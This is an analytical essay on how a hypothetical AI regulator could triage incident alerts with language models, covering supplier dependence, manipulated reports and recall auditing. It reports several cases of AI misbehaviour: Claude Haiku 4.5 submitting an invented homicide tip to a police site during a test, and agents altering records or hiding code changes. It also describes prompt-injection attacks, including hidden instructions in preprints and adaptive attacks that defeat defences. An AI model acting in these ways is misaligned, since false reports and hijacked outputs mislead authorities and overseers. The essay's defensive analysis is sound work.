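The FDA was wary of Anthropic, Elsa's supplier, from the start. A reviewer says in NOTUS's *They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software* (2025) that "FDA does not want to let the Anthropic engineers see our files." Elsa had no access to agency files at the time because of concerns about patient privacy, and Anthropic's employees couldn't work inside the FDA because they lacked security clearances. The reviewer acknowledged that this caution made Elsa less useful.

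By May 2026, the FDA had combined more than 40 sources of data into one platform and begun to connect Elsa to it. The agency says that Elsa doesn't train on anything staff enter or companies submit. Chew and Yang point out that this is a policy rather than a technical guarantee, and that it leaves open questions such as how long the supplier keeps prompts and who can read them. Suppliers also run automated checks for abuse, which can generate records about queries even if nobody stores the text. If an AI regulator's queries about one of a supplier's models rose tenfold in a week, the supplier could guess from these records alone that an investigation was coming.

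Robert Califf, who led the FDA twice, most recently until 2025, warned NOTUS that badly managed partnerships with technology companies can create harmful conflicts of interest. He was equally concerned that an agency that keeps its distance from these companies may not use the best technology, and he felt that the FDA had missed opportunities for this reason under his own leadership. Califf worked for Google's parent company between his terms.

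The conflict would be much greater if the alerts were about AI. Anthropic doesn't sell medicines, so it has little to gain from a file about a drug's side effects. But suppose an agency had used Claude to triage an automated alert about the visa application in May. Anthropic could have learned, before the agency contacted it, that the government knew about the event. It might have used that time to fix the fault, which would have been good for everyone, or to prepare its defence.

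An alert about a rival could be even more valuable to the supplier. Forty lines of an agent's log may show which tools the rival uses, how its safeguards work and where they have just failed. Tips from the supplier's own employees are the most sensitive, because a person who reports an employer would not expect the tip to pass through that employer's servers.

A contract can forbid the supplier to keep or read the alerts, and there is no evidence that Anthropic or Google has misused anything from Elsa. But the people and companies that send alerts can't verify that a supplier is complying. Near-miss reports are voluntary, and a company would have good reason to stop sending them if it suspected that its main competitor could read them.

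The FDA has a related problem. As Skadden explains, the agency may not use one drug company's application to inform its review of another's, and software that can search all applications at once could weaken this separation without anyone noticing. An AI regulator couldn't solve its own problem by copying this rule, because clustering is useful partly for showing that two companies' agents have the same fault, which requires comparing alerts from both.

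Sending each alert to a model from a company other than the one it concerns is not enough either. This would keep Anthropic's model away from alerts about Claude, but it might send them to OpenAI, which would profit most from reading them. An agency that rents its models can keep suppliers from handling alerts about themselves or alerts about their rivals, but not both.

Dependence could also make the agency slower to act. If it orders a dangerous model off the market, it may have to switch off its own triage model on the same day. Even without an order, a developer that discovers a serious fault may withdraw the model just as large numbers of alerts about it start to arrive.

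### What the alternatives cost

No single remedy deals with all of these problems. The estimates below are for the hypothetical agency.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Two suppliers kept ready | A second set of instructions and thresholds, with new tests after every update | Two companies can see the alerts instead of one |
| A fixed model version | Little at first, then a full retest when the supplier retires the version | Bans, withdrawal and confidentiality |
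| An open-weight model on government machines | Servers, staff to run them, and perhaps 33 more hours of reading a month | Bans, and a shortage of skilled staff |
| An in-house classifier | About 3,900 hours of labelling | New kinds of failure, and a shortage of skilled staff |
| A revalidation set owned by the agency | About 400 hours of labelling | Everything except finding out whether a replacement works |

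Having two suppliers would have helped most in the Elsa case, and the FDA partly had this protection. Gemini was already available inside Elsa when the order came, so staff did not lose the assistant altogether. But access to a second model does not mean the agency has tested it on the same work. Chew and Yang also warn that the move may lock the FDA into Google's products. If Gemini disappoints reviewers, they may take confidential material to ChatGPT or another tool outside Elsa's safeguards, and staff at an AI regulator would be tempted to do the same with alerts.

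Staying on one version of a model protects an agency from updates that change how alerts are ranked without warning. Chew and Yang cite OpenAI guidance that versions of the same model can behave differently. Staying on one version would not have helped against Trump's order, which applied to every version of Claude.

An open-weight model gives more protection, because the agency can run a copy on its own machines. The developer never sees the alerts and can't take the copy back, though a government could still order the agency to stop using it. The agency doesn't need much hardware, since 10,000 alerts a month is about 14 an hour. FDA's *Large Language Models Support Bioequivalence Evaluation* describes a similar project. Researchers want to build a portable model that would help reviewers judge whether a generic drug works like the original, and to train it further inside the agency's firewall.

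Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones depend heavily on the models and the task. In the most optimistic recent claim, Bansal says in *Open-Weight LLMs Have Caught Up on Accuracy* that open-weight models are now as accurate as the best closed ones on life-science documents such as regulatory submissions. This claim rests on Bansal's own test and needs independent confirmation. Hossain and colleagues, in the study of correlated errors, found that small open-weight models were wrong about three times as often as frontier models. Neither comparison used alerts about AI systems.

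The agency could afford a moderate lag. Suppose an open-weight model matched the 90% recall of the agency's current model but wrongly flagged 6% of harmless alerts instead of 4%. Staff would read 642 flagged alerts a month instead of 443, which would take an extra 33 hours a month. At the salary of $150,000 assumed earlier, this would cost about $41,000 a year. A loss of recall would be worse, because a model that caught only 80% of serious alerts would miss ten a month instead of five.

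In-house classifiers suit narrow tasks. For example, LabelComp, from the FDA's research centre, finds changes to the adverse events listed in drug labelling. FDA's *BERTox Initiative* lists a 2024 paper describing and validating it. For a classifier of serious AI alerts, the 3,900 hours of labelling would cost roughly $400,000, and the classifier would still detect only the kinds of failure in its training data. An HHS spokesperson told NOTUS that the FDA's earlier attempts at in-house models had been a "failure". The spokesperson was defending Elsa and gave no details, so the remark is weak evidence about whether another agency would do better.

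Running its own models makes an agency less dependent on a supplier but more dependent on a few employees, who may leave, as happened at the FDA. Commissioner Marty Makary and chief AI officer Jeremy Walsh presented Elsa 4.0 in May 2026. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that both had left by late July, along with the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but one specialist told Bilodeau it was unclear who now governed the agency's AI work. Athni adds that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some of them. Athni also says that staff who rely on AI for analysis may gradually lose the ability to spot its errors.

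### Testing a replacement model

A revalidation set is a collection of past alerts with labels that people have agreed on. The agency runs the old model and the proposed replacement on the same alerts and compares their errors. If two people each label the same 1,200 alerts, at ten minutes per alert, the set takes 400 hours of work to build.

A test set needs enough serious alerts to reveal a real decline in recall. If recall fell from 90% to 80%, a set with 50 serious alerts would show a drop from about 45 caught to 40, which could easily be chance. With 200, the drop would be from about 180 to 160, which chance would rarely produce. If the agency finds 45 serious alerts a month, it would need between four and five months to collect 200, so it would have to start before a ban arrives.

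The 200 serious alerts should include some that people found without the old model, such as by reading alerts at random or checking companies' logs of past incidents. If staff took all 200 from alerts the old model had flagged, the old model would score 100%. A replacement with the same true recall of 90% would score between 89% and 100%, depending on how similar its errors were, so it would probably look worse despite being just as good.

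The agency also has to reset its thresholds when it replaces a model. Two models can rank alerts equally well but use different parts of the scoring scale. If the new model generally gives lower scores, the old threshold might flag 200 alerts a month instead of 443, and the shorter queue could look like an improvement. Unread alerts from earlier months need new scores too, or the queue will mix scores that aren't comparable.

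Clustering may not need the same treatment, since an agency can keep its embedding model when it changes the language model that reads the documents. Chew and Yang may therefore overstate the work when they say the FDA would have to re-engineer and revalidate everything in Elsa, including the embeddings. If an agency does replace its embedding model, for example because it has moved to another company's cloud, it must recompute every stored embedding and choose a new similarity threshold, because embeddings from two different models are not comparable.

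When the agency tests a hosted model, the supplier may see the test. The alerts leave the agency's control each time it runs them through the company's service, and a company that kept them could train its next model to do well on them. The agency can reduce this risk by replacing part of the test set each year and reserving some alerts for use only when it is about to change models.

Above all, the agency should test the second supplier's model before needing it. HHS cut off Claude three days after the order. In that time, the hypothetical agency would receive about 1,000 alerts, five of them serious. It could run 1,200 test alerts through a new model within hours, but rewriting the instructions and finding the right threshold would probably take longer.

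## False, mass-produced and manipulated reports

Testing a triage model on past alerts shows how well it handles honest messages. But once companies and outsiders know that a model sorts the queue, some will have reasons to influence it. Other reports will be unintentionally false. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

| Problem | Who causes it | Likely motive | Is the report false? |
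|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic wording | A company reporting on its own system | To have the alert ranked low | Usually not |
| Flooding or accusation | An outsider or a rival | To bury other alerts, or to harm a competitor | Mostly |
| Prompt injection | Anyone whose text reaches the triage model | To change the model's score or summary | Not necessarily |
| Unprompted false report | An AI system | None that any person had | Yes |

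### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved homicides. Anthropic was running the model in an automated test, in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The tip read like a message from a hesitant witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

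Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, stopped the test and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then searched the website's records and found the tip marked as spam. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that nobody had forwarded it to them.

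The department said that its safeguards had limited the impact and that a person has to vet every tip before investigators follow it up. But the spam filter stopped this tip before it reached the vetting unit, so the case doesn't show how well human review works. Officials have not explained why the tip went to spam, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. If the filter reacted to the blank contact fields, it would also send a tip to spam if a frightened witness left those fields blank. Catching one false tip also doesn't show how many genuine tips are in the spam folder.

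A person might not have recognised the tip as false either, since many real tips are also vague. The best clue was the missing description, which a reader could have noticed only by comparing the tip with the web page. A triage model that received only the text of the tip could not have made that comparison. The police were able to confirm Anthropic's account because the website had kept the message, which is a good reason for an agency to keep everything its filters reject.

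Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* suggests that Claude was trying to blow the whistle. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change with further analysis. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

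O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes experiments in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police after being asked to do something that might be illegal. O'Reilly knew of no case of this outside research. But a model could one day send a true report by itself, so an agency shouldn't assume that all such reports are false.

The Philadelphia message is the first known case of an AI system sending the authorities a fake tip, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. False alerts from software that misreads real events are more familiar. In December 2025, CrimeRadar, an app that uses AI to monitor police radio, sent people in Columbia, Missouri, an alert that someone had shot a teenager downtown. The police chief said the app had attributed the shooting to dispatches from three other counties, according to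 KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025). The app sent its alerts to the public, not to an agency, but monitoring software could misread an AI agent's log in much the same way.

Developers can prevent some false reports at the source. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch unintended model actions. In tests, its new blocking measures stopped every case it had disclosed, but the company already knew what those cases looked like, so the result is weaker evidence that the measures would stop an unexpected form submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. That is fair for a single tip that nobody acted on, but a test that submits forms on random pages could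 send many more before anyone notices.

### Reports worded to score low

A company can lower an alert's score without writing anything untrue. It could describe the same event as "the agent submitted a visa application to the State Department" or as "a form-handling test continued outside its test environment, with no harm identified", and a triage model would probably rank the first description higher.

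The FDA routinely reviews every medical device report that the sender has classed as a death, but not every report in the other categories. Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, estimated that about 23% of the reports in which a patient had died were in another category, such as injury or malfunction. The study doesn't show that manufacturers did this deliberately, since a sender may sincerely believe that the device had nothing to do with the death. Even so, a rule based on the sender's category would miss many of the worst cases. The researchers found these cases by having software search the written descriptions, which also supports letting a model read the text.

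But a report's emphasis can steer a model that reads its text. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied language models as reviewers of scientific papers. Authors usually admit some limitations of their work, and the models' criticisms matched those admissions 4.5 times as closely as human reviewers' criticisms did. An author could exploit this by admitting small flaws and leaving out large ones. A company could do the same by describing a minor logging error at length and mentioning only in passing that the agent had used someone else's password.

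### Floods and false accusations

Public agencies have dealt with mass-produced messages for years. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. *Fake Comments*, a report by New York's attorney general (2021), found that nearly 18 million were fake. A 19-year-old student used software to submit over 7.7 million under invented names. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million more, many in the names of real people who had not consented.

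Simple duplicate checks catch floods of this kind when the messages share their wording, but language models make it easy to vary the wording. Weiss (2019), in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, used a model that is primitive by today's standards to send 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all those submitted. In a follow-up survey, people did no better than guessing at telling these comments from human ones. Weiss then told the government which comments were his so that it could disregard them.

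A sender who knows what scores highly can write alerts designed to rank near the top of the queue. The hypothetical agency reads its 450 top-ranked alerts each month and normally finds about 45 serious ones. Suppose someone adds 2,000 false alerts that score about as highly as the 443 genuine alerts the model flags. Staff can then read only 18% of these high-scoring alerts and will find about eight serious ones. This is still better than reading 450 alerts in order of arrival, which would find about two serious ones with or without the false alerts. But if the false alerts all score higher than the genuine ones, staff will spend the whole month on them and find no serious alerts.

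Clustering helps if the false alerts resemble one another, because staff can check a few and dismiss the rest. But someone who wanted to hide a real fault could exploit this by sending hundreds of obviously false alerts about it, hoping that staff would dismiss the genuine alert along with them.

A company can misuse a reporting channel against its rivals under its own name. In 2017 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the drug company ViroPharma of making 43 filings with the FDA and bringing three court cases to delay generic versions of one of its antibiotics. The FDA eventually rejected the company's arguments and approved the generics. The commission lost its case in 2019 because the law it had used covered only current or imminent violations, and ViroPharma had stopped years earlier. An AI developer could similarly send an agency repeated doubtful alerts about a competitor's agent.

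### Instructions to the triage model

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it has to assess as one sequence of text. The operator can label the two parts, and the model has learned to treat them differently, but it can fail to do so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that developers may never be able to rule out such attacks, and advises them to limit the damage a successful one can do.

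Some scientists have already tried to manipulate AI tools used in peer review. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding concealed instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions, which human readers would not normally see, asked AI tools for a favourable review. One author defended them as a trap for reviewers who were breaking the rules by using AI, while another called the practice inappropriate and said he would withdraw the paper.

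Experiments suggest that such instructions often work. Ye and colleagues found that concealed text raised the ratings that models gave to papers and made their reviews less like those of human experts. In their simulation, manipulating 5% of the reviews pushed 12% of the papers out of the top 30%. Manipulation would distort a triage queue in the same way, because moving one alert up moves another down.

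Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reports that very simple injections led some models to accept every paper. The effect is smaller than it sounds, because many of the models recommended accepting over 95% of papers without any injection. A model can therefore be a poor judge even when nobody is attacking it.

An agency's ranking may be harder to manipulate if its model compares alerts with one another than if it scores each one separately. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) added short, meaningless-looking phrases to texts that models were grading. The phrases raised scores considerably when the model graded each text by itself, but were much less effective when it compared two texts. They also worked on models other than the one used to find them. An attacker could therefore practise on a different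 model, so keeping the agency's choice of model secret would help only a little.

Separating the report from the instructions reduces the risk. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, marked or re-encoded untrusted text so that a model could recognise it throughout. This cut the success rate of their test attacks, which were fixed in advance, from over 50% to under 2%. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested spotlighting and 11 other defences with attacks that adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original studies had reported success rates near zero.

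An outsider would find it harder to adapt an attack to a triage model than these researchers did, because the agency wouldn't reveal the scores. A company that sends alerts every week could still learn something by noticing which ones lead to a phone call. Repeated attempts also make success much more likely. In tests that Anthropic published in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which it has since replaced, a single strong injection attempt succeeded about 5% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 63% of cases. Those attacks tried to make an agent take harmful actions, so the rates for altering a score could be higher or lower.

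Some newer systems stop injected text from triggering actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work from the trusted instructions alone, while another reads the untrusted text but can't change the plan. An agency could use this design to make sure that text in an alert never makes the system send an email or delete a file. The design would not protect the ranking of alerts, because the researchers acknowledge that injected text can still distort a summary, and it could distort a triage model's score in the same way.

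The planted text may not come from the sender. An agent's log often includes the contents of web pages, and someone may have put an injection in one of those pages to target the agent. A company that forwards the log in good faith also forwards the injection. Software that detects an injection in an alert should therefore send the alert to a person rather than reject it, so that the agency doesn't lose reports of attacks on AI agents.

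Letting the model rank alerts but not close them limits the harm from these reports, because a prompt injection can move an alert down the queue but can't remove it. An injection also can't affect the fixed rules, which check only the form's fields.

### Checking the sender and the contents

An agency that receives automated alerts from a few known companies can verify where each alert comes from. The company's software signs every alert with a secret key, and the agency checks the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature means that someone with access to the secret key sent the alert and that nobody has changed it since. This would keep most outsiders out of the automated feed, though they could still use the channel for public tips.

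A signed alert can still be false. ViroPharma filed under its own name, and a company's AI system could write a false alert and send it through the company's genuine account. Anthropic's alignment science blog describes case studies in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. An alert based on a mislabelled transcript would still have a valid signature.

Structured fields make important facts hard to overlook and leave less room for manipulation, because a drop-down list can't carry a hidden instruction. But a company can still choose the wrong answer, and new kinds of failure may not fit any of the options. The form needs some free text to describe those failures, so some risk of prompt injection remains.

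The raw log is the best check on deliberately false answers and mild wording, as it is on honest errors. The police chief in Missouri exposed the CrimeRadar alert in a similar way, by checking where the dispatches came from.

But the company also controls the log and could edit it before sending it. The agency can make this harder by requiring the company's software to send a hash of each section of the log as soon as that section is complete. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if the company later changes even one character, the new hash won't match. A matching hash proves only that the section hasn't changed since it was hashed, not that the monitor recorded everything. And if a company never sends an alert, the agency has no reason to ask for the log.

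Limits on each sender are better at stopping floods than at stopping single false reports. With a limit of 100 alerts a month, someone would need 20 identities to send 2,000. Getting them would be fairly easy unless senders had to prove who they were, since anyone could invent names, as the student did with his comments on net neutrality. A flat limit would also cut off a large developer whose agents were failing in large numbers. The agency could instead store every alert and limit only how many it reads from each sender each month, based on that sender's usual volume. If a sender's volume suddenly jumped, a person would look at a few of the extra alerts, since the jump might be a flood, a faulty monitor or an emergency.

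Repeated submissions can also be accidental. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, because it expected one more confirmation page. An agency that automatically blocked senders for repetition could miss real reports because of a mistake like this.

Penalties work best against companies and people the authorities can find. US law allows up to five years in prison for knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government, and three marketing companies paid over $4 million in penalties for their part in the fake net neutrality comments. Careful wording is much harder to punish, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a technically accurate sentence was a lie. The Philadelphia tip doesn't fit such a law well either, because no person seems to have intended to deceive the police.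 A rule for such cases would have to make developers responsible for what their systems submit, regardless of intent. The city says it will explore regulatory protections with state and federal partners.

### Anonymous reports

The Philadelphia form would probably have stopped Claude if it had required a login or a name, because Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or enter personal data. But that requirement would also have turned away witnesses who were afraid to be identified. AI regulators have the same problem with employees of AI companies, who may know about failures that no monitor has reported and who risk their careers by speaking up.

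If a triage model gives unsigned reports a lower score, it will push reports from employees who don't want their employer to identify them down the list. A filter for AI-written text will do the same, since an employee might ask a chatbot to rewrite a report so that the employer won't recognise the style. An employee who took no documents out of the building also can't attach the raw log that would make the report credible.

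Some existing channels accept anonymous reports while keeping the people who send them accountable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips under its reward programme if a lawyer submits them. The lawyer must know who the client is, but the commission finds out only before paying a reward. This deters invented tips and allows follow-up questions, but it is slow, and not everyone can find a lawyer. In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an encrypted channel that lets whistleblowers report anonymously and still receive questions from the office. The person reviewing a vague tip can then ask for a detail that only an insider would know, which tests the tip better than any score based on its text.

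Cryptography could also let the agency limit the number of reports from each person without learning who anyone is. A trusted body, such as a professional association, could check that someone works in the industry and issue them one digital token a month, using a method that prevents it from linking the token to any later report. The agency would accept one report per token. The body would still have to hold a list of members, and if only a few people at a company asked for tokens, the request itself could arouse suspicion. Issuing tokens automatically to every member would avoid that suspicion.

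An agency could also keep anonymous tips in a separate queue with its own readers, so that a flood of unsigned messages would not affect the review of companies' alerts. Genuine anonymous tips would still be much less likely to be read. If the hypothetical agency set aside 60 readings a month for anonymous tips and received 100 genuine ones, it would read 60% of them. If someone added 2,000 convincing fakes, each genuine tip would have about a 3% chance of being read.

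Requiring tokens or a lawyer only while a flood lasts would protect the queue most of the time without turning anyone away. But anyone able to start a flood could close the open channel, including a company that had just learned that an employee was about to use it. The agency would have to keep at least one other reporting channel open, such as a staffed phone line, which is expensive to run but much harder to fill with 2,000 messages.

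## Measuring precision and finding missed alerts

An agency can measure its triage model's precision with almost no extra work, because its staff read the flagged alerts anyway. At the hypothetical agency, 45 of the 443 flagged alerts are serious each month. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed alerts are among the 9,557 that nobody has read. But the agency needs to measure recall more, because staff notice low precision when it wastes their time, while a month of low recall looks the same to them as a month with few serious alerts.

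### What a clean sample proves

The obvious way to look for missed alerts is an audit sample, a random selection of alerts that people read to check the model. Suppose staff read 500 of the unflagged alerts, which takes 83 hours, and five of the 9,557 are serious. Each serious alert has a 5.2% chance of being in the sample (500 ÷ 9,557), so the chance that the sample contains none of the five is about:

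(1 − 500 ÷ 9,557)⁵ = 0.76

Staff would read 500 alerts and find nothing about three times in four. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples like this can make recall look perfect when it isn't.

A more useful calculation is how many serious alerts the model could have missed without any appearing in the sample. If it had missed M of them, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − 500 ÷ 9,557) to the power of M. This falls below 5% only when M reaches 56, so at 95% confidence a clean sample still allows 55 misses. With 45 serious alerts caught and 55 missed, recall would be 45%. The agency could truthfully report that it had found no errors in 500 checked alerts while its model was missing more than half of the serious ones.

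To show that there are no more than five misses, the sample must be so large that six misses would have only a 5% chance of all escaping it:

(1 − n ÷ 9,557)⁶ = 0.05

This gives a sample of about 3,750 alerts, which would take five readers a month to read. Even then the agency would probably not get its proof, which requires a sample with no misses. If there really are five misses, the sample will usually include about two of them.

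| Unflagged alerts read | Reading time | Chance of finding none of the five misses | Misses that a clean sample still allows | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 hours | 97% | About 460 | 9% |
| 500 | 83 hours | 76% | 55 | 45% |
| 2,400 | 400 hours | 24% | 10 | 82% |
| 3,750 | 625 hours | 8% | 5 | 90% |

Combining several months of samples gives a more reliable estimate. If staff read 500 unflagged alerts every month for a year, they should find about three of the year's 60 misses. Scaling up from three gives an estimated recall of 90%, but with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. The calculation also assumes the model was equally accurate all year, which may not be true if the supplier updated it.

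### How courts test discarded documents

Lawyers have the same problem in American lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions. Software or keyword searches discard most of each collection before a lawyer reads it. Lawyers call the share of discarded documents that are relevant "elusion". At the hypothetical agency, elusion is 5 ÷ 9,557, or 0.05%.

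In a case about the price of a drug for multiple sclerosis and infant seizures, the plaintiffs asked for a random sample of the documents that keyword searches had not returned. The defendant objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required the sample, with a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error.

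That standard means reading about 2,400 documents:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² = 2,401

Here 1.96 is the number of standard errors for 95% confidence, and 0.5 is the most cautious guess about the share of relevant documents. A small correction for the size of the collection gives 2,399, which became so customary that *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" on it.

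The 2% margin applies to elusion, not recall, which makes a big difference when relevant items are rare. Two per cent of 9,557 alerts is 191, nearly four times the number of serious alerts the agency receives in a month. The uncertainty is smaller when a sample contains few or no misses, as the table shows. But Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, are right that samples of this size give only a coarse estimate of recall. Such samples can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

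A patent dispute over fans worn around the neck shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. One company, Deal Genius, sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents its searches had not returned and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. Scaled up, this implies about 490 missed documents, compared with the 54 Deal Genius had handed over. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number missed could be from about 60 to 1,800. Its opponent then proposed one more search, which turned up 28 documents, all relevant. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro required the company to review the results of a broader search as well. An agency that finds one missed alert could similarly use embeddings to look for others like it, which is much less work than reading another 2,400 randomly chosen alerts.

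*Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) set out a more thorough test for an antitrust case about chicken. An expert reads 3,000 documents: 500 that the review marked as relevant, 500 that a person read and rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded. The documents are mixed together, and the expert isn't told which group each came from. The lawyers then scale up each group's result to the group's full size.

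The agency could adapt this test to check its readers and its model together. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that readers recognise only 38 of the 45 serious alerts that the model flags. An audit team then rereads all 443 flagged alerts and samples the rest:

| Group | Alerts in the group | Alerts the auditors read | Serious alerts they find | Estimated serious alerts in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
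| Flagged, and readers called them serious | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Flagged, but readers dismissed them | 405 | 405 | 7 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 9,557 | 2,000 | 1 | 4.8 |

Estimated recall is 38 ÷ (38 + 7 + 4.8), or 76%, for the whole process and 90% for the model alone. The whole-process estimate would have been 84% if the auditors had found no serious alerts among the 2,000, and 70% if they had found two. A single alert can therefore change the estimate by six to eight percentage points.

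Grossman and Cormack criticise software vendors for reporting only the recall of their own tool. If keyword searches find 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and people recognise 75% of what remains, the combined recall is 42%. Gilbert's test also misses earlier losses, because it relies on the collection having been complete before the review began and doesn't sample what keywords had already excluded. An agency with a spam filter should include the spam folder in its audit, since the false tip to the Philadelphia police ended up there.

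### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Staff can find more missed alerts without reading more alerts overall if they know roughly where to look. Most triage models score each alert, and one that scored just below the threshold is more likely to be a miss than one that scored close to zero. In stratified sampling, the agency divides the alerts into groups and samples some more heavily than others.

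Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged alerts scored just below the threshold and include four of the five misses. If staff draw 400 of the 500 alerts they read from this group and 100 from the other 8,557, their chance of finding at least one miss rises from 24% to 87%.

Staff then have to reweight the results, because they sampled a much larger share of one group than of the other. Each miss found near the threshold counts as 1,000 ÷ 400 = 2.5 missed alerts, and each miss found elsewhere counts as 8,557 ÷ 100, or about 86. If staff find two near the threshold and none elsewhere, they estimate five misses in total and a recall of 90%.

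This works well only if the model is unsure about the alerts it gets wrong. A new kind of failure could get a very low score, and even if the agency reads 100 low-scoring alerts and finds no misses, that group could still contain up to about 250 at 95% confidence. The agency gets a better estimate of ordinary errors but a weaker guarantee about errors the model makes confidently. It should therefore still read a reasonable number of low-scoring alerts, and perhaps sample more heavily from very small clusters, where a new fault is likely to start.

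Mengesha and colleagues also sampled by group when they checked how well a model sorted AI incidents. They took up to the same number of full matches, partial matches and non-matches, and shuffled them before people rated them. Checking equal numbers is a good way to find errors in rare categories, but the unweighted results describe only the sample, not the whole database.

### Seeded alerts

Seeded alerts are test alerts with known right answers. The agency places them in the stream to see whether the model and the readers catch them, so nobody has to read thousands of harmless alerts to find a few serious ones. If the agency adds 100 serious seeded alerts and the model flags 90, the model's estimated recall is 90%, with a range of about 82% to 95%.

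Airport security has used the same idea for years. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes software that randomly adds images of bombs to the X-ray images that screeners see. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the luggage is real and only the threat is fake.

In 2016, GAO found that some airports had not reported data on how well their screeners identified prohibited items, although TSA policy required it. TSA officials also said they did not systematically analyse test results for national trends. An agency that seeds alerts will likewise learn little unless it collects and analyses the results.

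TSA also tests checkpoints by sending people through with hidden items. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screeners, their equipment or their procedures had failed more than half of a recent set of such tests. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source said it was "in the ballpark". The figure comes from one unnamed person and concerns undercover tests, not images added by software. But testing a whole checkpoint is a good model for an AI regulator. If the agency submits a seeded alert through the ordinary reporting form instead of adding it directly to the model's queue, it also tests the spam filter, the duplicate check and the routing.

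The results are reliable only to the extent that the seeded alerts resemble the real ones the model misses. Staff who write seeded alerts will tend to use failures they already know about, and the model may handle those unusually well. Logs from companies' past incidents are better material. The agency also has to replace its seeded alerts regularly, much as TSA's testers switch to harder tests once officers learn to recognise the old ones.

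Seeded alerts also raise the share of serious alerts in the flagged pile, from 10% to 25% if the model flags 90 of them along with the usual 443 alerts. This may help readers, who tend to miss rare targets, but it will make their results in months with seeded alerts look better than their normal performance. Someone also has to remove each seeded alert before a duty officer phones a company about a made-up event.

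The agency could also use seeded alerts to decide how far down a ranked list to read. Suppose it adds 20 and tells staff to stop once they have reached 18 of them, or 90%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that rules like this fall short of their target because they check the result repeatedly and stop the first time it meets the target. In this example, staff would reach on average only 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, of the real serious alerts, assuming the model ranks real and seeded alerts alike. Waiting for the nineteenth seeded alert would bring the average to about 90%. The same bias arises if an agency keeps adjusting its threshold until an old audit sample gives the result the agency wants.

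### Two independent searches

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture-recapture, and it also works for alerts. Suppose two people separately read the 443 flagged alerts. One finds 36 serious alerts, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second reader found 28 of the first reader's 36, or 78%, so the second reader's 35 should be about 78% of the total:

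estimated total = 36 × 35 ÷ 28 = 45

Together the readers found 43 different serious alerts, so about two escaped both of them.

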